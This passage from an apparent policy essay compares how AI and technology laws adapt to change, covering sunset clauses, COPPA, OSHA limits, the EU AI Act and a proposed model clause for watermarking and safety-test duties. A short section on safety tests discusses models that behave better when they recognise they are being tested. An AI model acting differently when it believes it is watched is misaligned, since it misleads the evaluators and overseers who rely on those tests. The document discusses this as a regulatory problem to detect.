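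The expiry date also applies only to the chapter of the code named in the repeal clause, which contains the office and its programme. Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* describes the extension more broadly, as keeping the act's provisions in effect until July 2027. The duty to disclose was in a different chapter in 2024, and its 2025 replacement is in another. If the legislature does nothing, the office will close but the duty will continue, and the duty's definition of AI technology will refer to a section that no longer exists.

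The office's agreements with companies make better use of expiry dates. Under Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), an agreement that relaxes a rule for one company can last at most 12 months, and the office can extend it twice. The office must audit the company regularly and tell legislators what it has learned. It can also end the agreement at any time, so the ordinary rule applies again if the experiment goes badly.

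### A temporary ban on state AI laws

Expiry dates can also limit a ban on regulation. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft federal bill that would override state AI laws for three years. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from adding new duties on catastrophic risk. The House had approved a ten-year ban in 2025, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

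If Congress could not agree to renew a three-year ban on state AI laws, the states would regain their power to regulate. Companies and legislators who preferred a single national rule would therefore have to win another vote to keep the ban. This would give them a reason to accept a federal safety law in the meantime, because a good one would strengthen the case for renewal.

But a temporary ban would produce little evidence about the laws it blocks. After three years Congress would know more about AI, but not whether state rules like California's or New York's prevent harm or burden developers. A short time limit also doesn't guarantee that the states would get their power back. In 1998 Congress banned new state taxes on internet access for three years, then renewed the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016.

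### What the deadlines achieved

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the law professor Jacob Gersen argued that temporary laws suit newly recognised risks because a legislature can act early and then decide again when it knows more. Temporary laws also require supporters to assemble a majority to keep them, rather than requiring opponents to assemble one to repeal them.

The FTC had better information for its second decision under COPPA than for its first, because public comments corrected its forecast. But the agency mainly asked whether better methods had arrived, and only later whether its own concession was delaying them. The EU reached its deadline twice without reliable data. Utah's legislators decided before the act had been in force for a year. In each case the expiry date ensured a decision, but the quality of that decision depended on what had been measured beforehand.

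Sofia Ranchordas, who accepts some temporary uncertainty to keep laws up to date, also studies experimental regulations. These apply a rule for a limited time, often to a limited group, so that legislators can learn from the results. The EU's exemption lacked a common definition of an error, which is a basic requirement of an experiment. The companies could have agreed on one in 2021, or the regulation could have exempted only companies that used one.

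A sunset clause can make supporters of a measure win a vote to renew it, but the EU exemption shows that voting rules can move that burden to opponents. In March 2026, the exemption's supporters failed to win a majority. By July, the voting rule had put the burden on opponents, who lost despite having more votes than supporters. Whether a sunset clause protects sceptics therefore depends on the renewal procedure as well as the expiry date.

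Critics of sunset clauses expect legislators to renew expiring laws out of habit. The FTC's two extensions, the EU's first extension and Utah's extension fit that prediction, as do the poorly attended renewal debates that Molloy and colleagues found in their study of emergency laws. The April 2026 lapse shows that renewal is not automatic. It also shows why legislators usually prefer to renew, since a lapse ends the useful parts of a measure along with the disputed ones.

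Each deadline also encourages lobbying. In a joint letter in March 2026, children's organisations called the withdrawal of the exemption "irresponsible", according to B.T.'s *EU forlænger ordning med scanning af beskeder for overgrebsmateriale* (2026), a Danish news report. On the other side, EDRi credits the thousands of people who contacted politicians. Such campaigns take up time that legislators could have spent on the permanent law. But critics also used the deadline to protect encrypted messages, an opportunity that a permanent exemption would not have given them. Lobbying is a bigger concern where only one side is organised, as may happen when an obscure technical duty comes up for renewal.

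A sunset clause's effect on investment depends on whether it ends a duty or an exemption. Suppose a company must spend $2 million on a system for marking AI-generated images. The system costs $200,000 per year of compliance if the duty lasts ten years, but $1 million per year if it lasts two. A company that expects the duty to lapse will prefer a cheap temporary fix, or spend the money on lobbying against renewal. An expiring exemption should encourage investment, because the company will soon need a better method, but only if the company expects the exemption to end on schedule. After 2002, websites had good reason to doubt that the FTC would let the e-mail method lapse.

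Even so, putting an expiry date on one method, as the FTC did, is better than putting one on a whole safety law. If the e-mail method had lapsed, websites would still have had to obtain a parent's consent, but by a stronger method. A legislature could likewise let its approval of a particular watermarking technique expire while keeping the duty to mark images. A regulator that wanted to keep an old technique would then have to show that it still worked.

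## How the cases compare

The table compares the laws on four points: who decides that the technology has changed, whether the duty can become stricter or looser, who must prove that it should change, and what applies if nobody acts. It leaves out Colorado's first AI law, which the state replaced before enforcing it.

| Law | Who decides | Which way the duty can move | Who must prove the case | If nobody acts |
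|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA exposure limits, 1970 | OSHA, subject to the courts | Up or down | OSHA for a new limit, employers for relief from it | The old limit stays |
| US car exhaust limits, 1970 | Congress, or the EPA for a one-year delay | Only later, unless Congress changes the limits | Manufacturers | The limits apply on time |
| CALEA wiretaps, 1994 | Industry, then the FCC | Up or down | The FCC, before it changes a standard | The general duty applies |
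| DMCA technical measures, 1998 | Copyright owners and online companies | Up, if both sides agree | Whoever says that a tool qualifies | Platforms have no measure to accommodate |
| COPPA e-mail consent, since 2005 | FTC | Up or down | Whoever wants to end the method | The method stays |
| New Jersey smart guns, 2002 | Attorney general | From no duty to a full duty | The state, that a smart gun is on sale | No duty |
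| California microstamping, 2007 | Department of Justice | From no duty to a full duty | The department, on patents only | No duty before the certificate, a full duty after it |
| EU scanning exemption, 2021 | Parliament and Council | Longer, narrower or ended | Supporters at first reading, opponents at second | The exemption ends |
| UK message scanning, 2023 | Ofcom and a minister | Up or down, for one company at a time | Ofcom | No duty |
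| EU marking of AI content, 2024 | National authorities or the AI Office | Up or down | Providers that have not signed the Code | Providers must still apply a mark |
| EU high-risk AI, 2024 | Standards bodies, then the Commission | Up or down | Authorities, if a provider follows a listed standard | The duties start on fixed dates |
| EU compute threshold, 2024 | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Up or down | The Commission | 10^25 stays |
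| California marking of AI content, 2024 | Courts | Up or down | The state | Providers must still hide a record |
| Utah AI office, 2024 | Legislature | Longer, changed or ended | Supporters of renewal | The office closes, but the disclosure duty stays |
| Chinese AI labels, 2025 | The government | Up or down | Nobody, since inspectors can measure a label | The old standard stays |
| Texas defence based on NIST guidance, 2025 | NIST | Easier or harder to use | The firm | The latest edition applies |
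| California and New York safety frameworks, 2025 | The developer | Up or down | The state, that a developer broke its promise | The developer's old text stays |

Most of these laws allow change in both directions on paper, so the direction allowed (third column) explains few of the differences in their results. The effect of inaction (last column) explains more. Only the EU's scanning exemption and Utah's AI office end if no one acts. In most of the other cases, inaction preserves the existing position, so those who prefer it don't need to do anything.

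### When a method matured

Two of these laws have clearly led to stricter duties without a new statute. OSHA cut the limits for vinyl chloride and lead, and the FCC added functions to the wiretap standard and later extended the duty to broadband. Both agencies could make binding rules, and both were under strong pressure to act. The power to make rules was not enough by itself, since OSHA left most of its other limits at the 1971 level.

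Elsewhere, methods improved without the duty becoming stricter. The FTC approved better ways to check a parent's consent but still let websites use the weak one. California's microstamping duty took effect in 2013 without a new statute, but only because a patent obstacle had gone, so its start is weak evidence of whether the method worked. The EU's marking duty can become stricter as the state of the art advances, but it began in August 2026, too recently to show whether authorities will demand more from providers as watermarks improve.

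### When a method failed or never arrived

The results fall into five groups:

- A minimum remained. Workers in lead smelters still had respirators when the ventilation fell short. Telephone companies owed the full wiretap duty before any standard existed, although the FCC postponed the deadline when no equipment was ready.
- The duty never began, as with New Jersey's first smart-gun law and the DMCA's technical measures.
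- The government postponed it, as with American car exhaust and the EU's high-risk AI.
- A formality remained, as with COPPA's e-mail method. A safety test that every new model recognises could become a similar ritual in California and New York.
- The duty worked as a ban, as California's first microstamping law did for new semiautomatic pistols.

The respirator case suggests that a minimum requirement can survive if companies can already meet it without the method that failed. Employers could already buy respirators, which did not depend on that method. Similarly, providers can apply China's labels without any watermark.

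### Pairs of similar laws

CALEA and the DMCA differ mainly in what they require when no standard exists. The FBI's persistence and the similarity of telephone networks to one another also helped CALEA.

New Jersey's two smart-gun laws are a closer match because they cover the same product in the same state. The 2019 law removed the main reason for a boycott, but it also added a commission and technical standards, and it still depends on a manufacturer applying for approval. The effect of the law's new design is therefore still unproven.

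The Occupational Safety and Health Act itself contains two procedures that can be compared. The fast one, available for the first two years, produced hundreds of limits, while the permanent one has produced few. They differ most obviously in the burden of proof, but OSHA also copied the early limits from existing standards, while the later rules demanded real changes and attracted lawsuits.

The FTC's e-mail method had an expiry date until 2005 and none afterwards. The agency kept and reviewed the method in both periods, so the expiry date made less difference than one might expect.

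### Schrepel's fourteen criteria

These comparisons rest on a handful of laws with well-documented histories. In *Adaptive Regulation*, the law professor Thibault Schrepel (2026) compared laws more systematically. He checked the texts of eight EU acts on the digital economy, including the AI Act, the Digital Services Act on online platforms and the Chips Act on semiconductors, against fourteen criteria. The acts were adopted between 2022 and 2024. The criteria follow the steps by which a law might change: officials notice a problem, something prompts them to act, they have a procedure for changing the rules, and they learn from the result.

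| Step | Schrepel's criteria, as questions | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Must regulators collect data? Do firms send data in real time? Can software process it? | Some compulsory reports, but no real-time or machine-readable data |
| Triggers | Does the act define indicators? Does it set dates for reviews? Are reviews compulsory? | Indicators and yearly or four-yearly reviews, but the Commission chooses whether to propose changes |
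| Changes | What is the procedure? What can the Commission change by itself? Which parts can change? In which direction? | The Commission can amend annexes, but only the legislature can change the definition of AI |
| Learning | Is a body responsible for proposing changes? Who can start a revision? Must officials consult outsiders? Must they assess the impact first? | Several specialised bodies and much consultation, but only the Commission can start a revision |

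The AI Act did better than most of the other EU digital laws on indicators, consultation and learning. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) cites Schrepel's view that the Act is potentially among the most adaptive of these laws. Schrepel still considers all eight laws inadequate. Only the Digital Services Act requires anything close to real-time data, and under every law the Commission alone decides whether to begin a revision. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025) compares the result to an immune system that detects germs but cannot produce antibodies.

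The method is seriously limited because it measures only what a text permits. The Commission has probably never used its power over the compute threshold, while New York's legislature rewrote the RAISE Act quickly without any special procedure. The criteria also focus on how an act can be amended, although much of the AI Act's technical content will be in harmonised standards and codes. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, points out that the Code for general-purpose models lets officials update expectations without amending the law.

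Schrepel's shorter article also states, incorrectly, that the Commission can add high-risk uses of AI to the list but cannot remove them. Article 7(3) allows removals under strict conditions. The error matters because the direction of change is one of the fourteen criteria, and because Article 7(3) is one of the few provisions that allow a law to become more lenient only under a stated safeguard.

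Roger Clarke, who scored the AI Act against a different set of criteria, warns that trying to score it objectively would be futile, and that scoring is useful because it makes assessors look at each criterion. It is sensible to read Schrepel's results the same way. A law could meet all fourteen criteria and still protect people badly if officials used their flexibility to weaken it.

### Should a law name the technology?

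Since the late 1990s the EU has favoured technology neutrality, the principle that a law should regulate what a technology does without naming or preferring a particular technology. Neutral laws should last longer because they do not mention methods that may disappear. In *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, Atte Ojanen tested this claim on the AI Act by studying nine policy documents from its drafting, including the final text.

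Ojanen found that technological neutrality helped the EU AI Act in some places and hurt it in others. The act's broad definition of AI allows it to cover techniques not yet invented. But the original proposal classified systems by their intended use, and a model like the one behind ChatGPT has no single use. The legislature solved this by adding rules for general-purpose models, including the compute threshold. France, Germany and Italy objected that these rules regulated a technology instead of its applications. They were right, but without the rules the act would have missed some of the decade's most important AI systems. Ojanen concludes that provisions should be judged by whether they widen or narrow the law's reach as technology changes.

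Technology-neutral wording can also hide political choices. If the law only requires "appropriate" accuracy, a standards committee must decide how many errors are acceptable. Ojanen cites the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who sees an advantage in naming technologies because elected representatives must debate the law again when it goes out of date.

The think tank CERRE (2025) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that parts of the AI Act are not neutral enough and could lock in today's business arrangements. For example, the act gives separate duties to those who build a model and those who build a system around it, but companies increasingly combine or share these roles. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 policy and technical documents, and found no clear, consistent boundary between the two terms. Broad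 terms can therefore leave a company unsure which duties it has.

The older cases suggest that it matters where a law names a technology. CALEA described a result without specifying the equipment, so the FCC could apply it to broadband. California's first microstamping law named one method in the duty itself, so it could not achieve its purpose when nobody used that method. COPPA combined a technology-neutral duty with an exception for e-mail, and the exception has outlasted the conditions that justified it.

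### Was the AI Act saved by luck?

Schrepel uses the arrival of ChatGPT in November 2022 to argue that broad principles cannot keep a law workable once its basic categories stop making sense. The EU could add a chapter on general-purpose models only because it had not yet adopted the AI Act. If ChatGPT had arrived a year or two later, Schrepel argues, the old design would already have been law.

Uuk replies that outsiders had warned of the gap in August 2021, and that the Council's presidency had raised separate treatment for general-purpose AI by that November. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which gave one of those warnings, and so has an interest in this account, but the dates support it. They show that legislators can hear about a problem before a crisis, but not that the EU would have amended a finished law as readily.

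The EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus about eight months after the Commission proposed the change, which is faster than Schrepel's argument implies. But the amendment mainly gave companies more time, and one that imposed new duties on them would probably have met more resistance.

### Three rival approaches

Schrepel proposes keeping principles in the statute and putting technical details in rules that officials revise often. Every review would end in either a proposed change or a published reason for keeping the rule. In The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, Schrepel suggests thresholds, such as a number of reported incidents or a level of compliance costs for small firms, above which the EU would have to revise the law. Governments representing at least 35% of the EU's population could also demand a review. Schrepel responds to the objection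 that firms need stable law by arguing that they need to know their present duties and how those duties might change, which they can learn from a published procedure.

Detailed rules give firms clear answers, but they can be hard to keep current, as OSHA's old limits show. A duty to review those limits would have put pressure on the agency but would not have given it the evidence that judges demanded for each one.

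The second approach is to legislate a broad duty, such as "take reasonable care", and let courts and agencies work out what it means. The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow argued that detailed rules take more work to write than broad standards but are easier to predict and apply. A posted speed limit is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, which Montana tried from 1995 to 1998, is a standard. By this reasoning, detailed rules make sense when many firms need the same answer, as the hundreds of companies that generate images do. A broad duty suits the few developers of frontier models, because an agency can examine each of them and the technology changes too quickly for a list of required tests to stay current.

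In *Law Proofing the Future*, Gregory Dickinson (2026) defends a third approach, which is usually not to legislate for a new technology at all. Fraud, negligence and contract law already apply to AI, and courts can extend them case by case once they know what harm has occurred, whereas legislators have to guess how a technology will develop. Large companies also have the most influence over what legislators write. Dickinson also argues that public blame makes regulators too cautious. People blame the US Food and Drug Administration when it approves a harmful drug, but seldom notice the patients who died waiting for it to approve a good one.

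Dickinson's main example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress aimed at hackers. It punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to certain computers. Congress later extended it to practically every computer on the internet, so under a broad reading of that phrase, an employee who checked personal e-mail at work might have broken the law. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. Dickinson presents the case as a warning against laws on particular technologies, but it is at least as much a warning about vague wording, since the courts took 35 years to settle what the phrase meant.

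Some of the cases support restraint. New Jersey, for example, would probably have done better with no law than with its 2002 smart-gun law. But waiting for harm works poorly when the harm is slow, hard to trace or irreversible. Vinyl chloride causes cancer years after exposure, and a manufacturer that cut exposure within months of OSHA's intervention could evidently have done so earlier. A person deceived by a fake video can sue for fraud only after finding out who made it, and a mark is partly meant to help with that. Damages could not undo the kind of catastrophe that the frontier AI laws address.

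Dickinson accepts that some new laws are necessary, provided they are rare, modest and general. The practical disagreement is therefore about which risks justify a new law and how much of that law officials should be able to rewrite.

### A model clause

The following clause is an attempt to combine the features that worked. An annex to the law would contain the technical details.

1. Minimum. Every provider shall apply the minimum measures in the annex, whatever they cost.
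2. Best feasible method. Every provider shall also use the most effective method that is technically feasible for providers of its kind, unless it proves that the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.
3. Reassessment. At least once a year, and within 90 days of any petition supported by evidence, the authority shall test the methods in use and publish a reasoned decision to approve or reject each one. An approval expires after 18 months.
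4. Replacement. A method has failed if it performs below the level in the annex. A provider that knows or should know of a failure shall tell the authority within 14 days and replace the method within 90. If no feasible replacement exists, it shall apply the fallback measures in the annex until one does.
5. Changes. The authority may amend the annex, but may relax it only if the overall level of protection does not fall.

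Several parts have precedents. Under CALEA, anyone can petition the FCC, and a carrier that delayed cannot use its lack of equipment as an excuse. The last paragraph follows Article 7 of the AI Act. The European Union's Digital Omnibus has a similar condition, which lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements for certain products if other safety laws protect people equally well.

The expiry date applies only to the approval, so the duty continues. If the authority does nothing for 18 months, a provider loses its official approval and must itself show that its method is good enough. Firms that want certainty therefore have a reason to press the authority to act, whereas OSHA's delays favoured firms that wanted to keep the old limits.

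The annex might look like this for two duties. The figures are only illustrations.

| Part of the annex | Marks on AI-generated images | Safety tests for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum measures | Signed metadata and a free detection tool | Tests for listed dangers, protection of the model against theft, and incident reports |
| Level below which a method has failed | The detector finds 80% of marked images after ordinary editing or the use of a free, easy removal tool | The results no longer predict how the model behaves in real work |
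| Fallback measures | A public warning that the watermark is unreliable, and a search tool based on fingerprints | A narrower release, closer monitoring and human approval of risky actions |

### The clause applied to watermarks

The minimum includes a detection tool because a mark that nobody can read is useless. The European Commission likewise considers that a provider that marks its output but offers no means of detection does not comply with Article 50(2).

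The clause's effect depends on which attacks the second row counts. If the annex counted expert attacks like those of Kassis and Hengartner, every scheme they tested would have failed on the first day, and providers would have depended on the fallback measures. If it counted only cropping and compression, a watermark could keep its approval even after millions of people had downloaded an app that removes it. Under the wording in the table, the duty to replace a watermark begins when someone turns an expert's method into an easy-to-use tool.

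Suppose a tool defeats one company's watermark in March. The company has until about mid-June to install a better one, and a journalist or competitor who notices first can petition the authority. If the tool defeats every known watermark, the signed metadata and fallback measures remain. If a university later publishes a watermark that survives the tool, the second paragraph requires providers to adopt it as soon as feasible, without waiting for the legislature.

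The clause is much less useful for text that people copy from a chatbot, because that text has no metadata. The minimum could require the chatbot to identify itself, but the notice would disappear when a user pasted the answer elsewhere. The remaining option is logging, which reduces privacy. Whichever drafting technique it used, the legislature would have to decide openly whether to accept that loss of privacy.

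### The clause applied to safety tests

It is harder to show that a safety test has failed. One way is to compare a model's behaviour when it recognises a test with its behaviour when it does not. If a model misbehaves in 1 of 200 tests that it recognises (0.5%) and in 12 of 200 that it does not (6%), the recognised tests seriously understate the danger.

The comparison is of little use if the model recognises nearly every test. If only eight tests go unrecognised, a model that misbehaves 6% of the time has about a 61% chance (0.94^8) of passing all eight, so a clean record would be almost no evidence of good behaviour. The provider should therefore have to show that its test is still informative, because the authority may be unable to prove otherwise.

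If the provider cannot do so and has no better test, the fallback measures apply. Like respirators in a smelter, they reduce the danger without relying on the measurement that failed. The provider could still release its model, for example to a limited group of customers and with a person approving each risky action. The fallback measures are a stronger consequence than New York's law provides.

Replacing tests also makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. The authority could reduce this problem by requiring developers to run both the old and new tests for one release.

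### What the clause would cost

The authority would need engineers who can break watermarks and design evaluations, and governments have to compete with AI companies for them. According to Uuk, the EU's AI Office employs more than 125 people and can consult a panel of 60 independent experts, so a body of the necessary size is possible, although the AI Office has many other tasks. If courts required as much evidence for each decision as they did from OSHA, yearly reassessment would soon become impossible. The statute would therefore have to specify what evidence is enough.

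A wrong finding of failure would make companies discard a good method, perhaps for a worse one that nobody had yet learned to attack. Companies would need a quick right of appeal, but each appeal would keep a doubtful method in use for longer. The clause requires evidence because a competitor might also file a petition just to cause trouble.

Publishing the reasons for a rejection could show people how to remove a mark or deceive a test. The authority could withhold the technical details until providers had replaced the method, but the public would then have to trust the authority for up to 90 days.

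Small firms would find it hardest to replace watermarks often, since they have fewer engineers. They could buy a watermark from a supplier, but they would then depend on the large companies that are likely to sell the best ones. Those companies would also have the most staff to send to the authority's consultations. The clause gives outsiders a right to petition, but it does not remove the influence that worries Dickinson.
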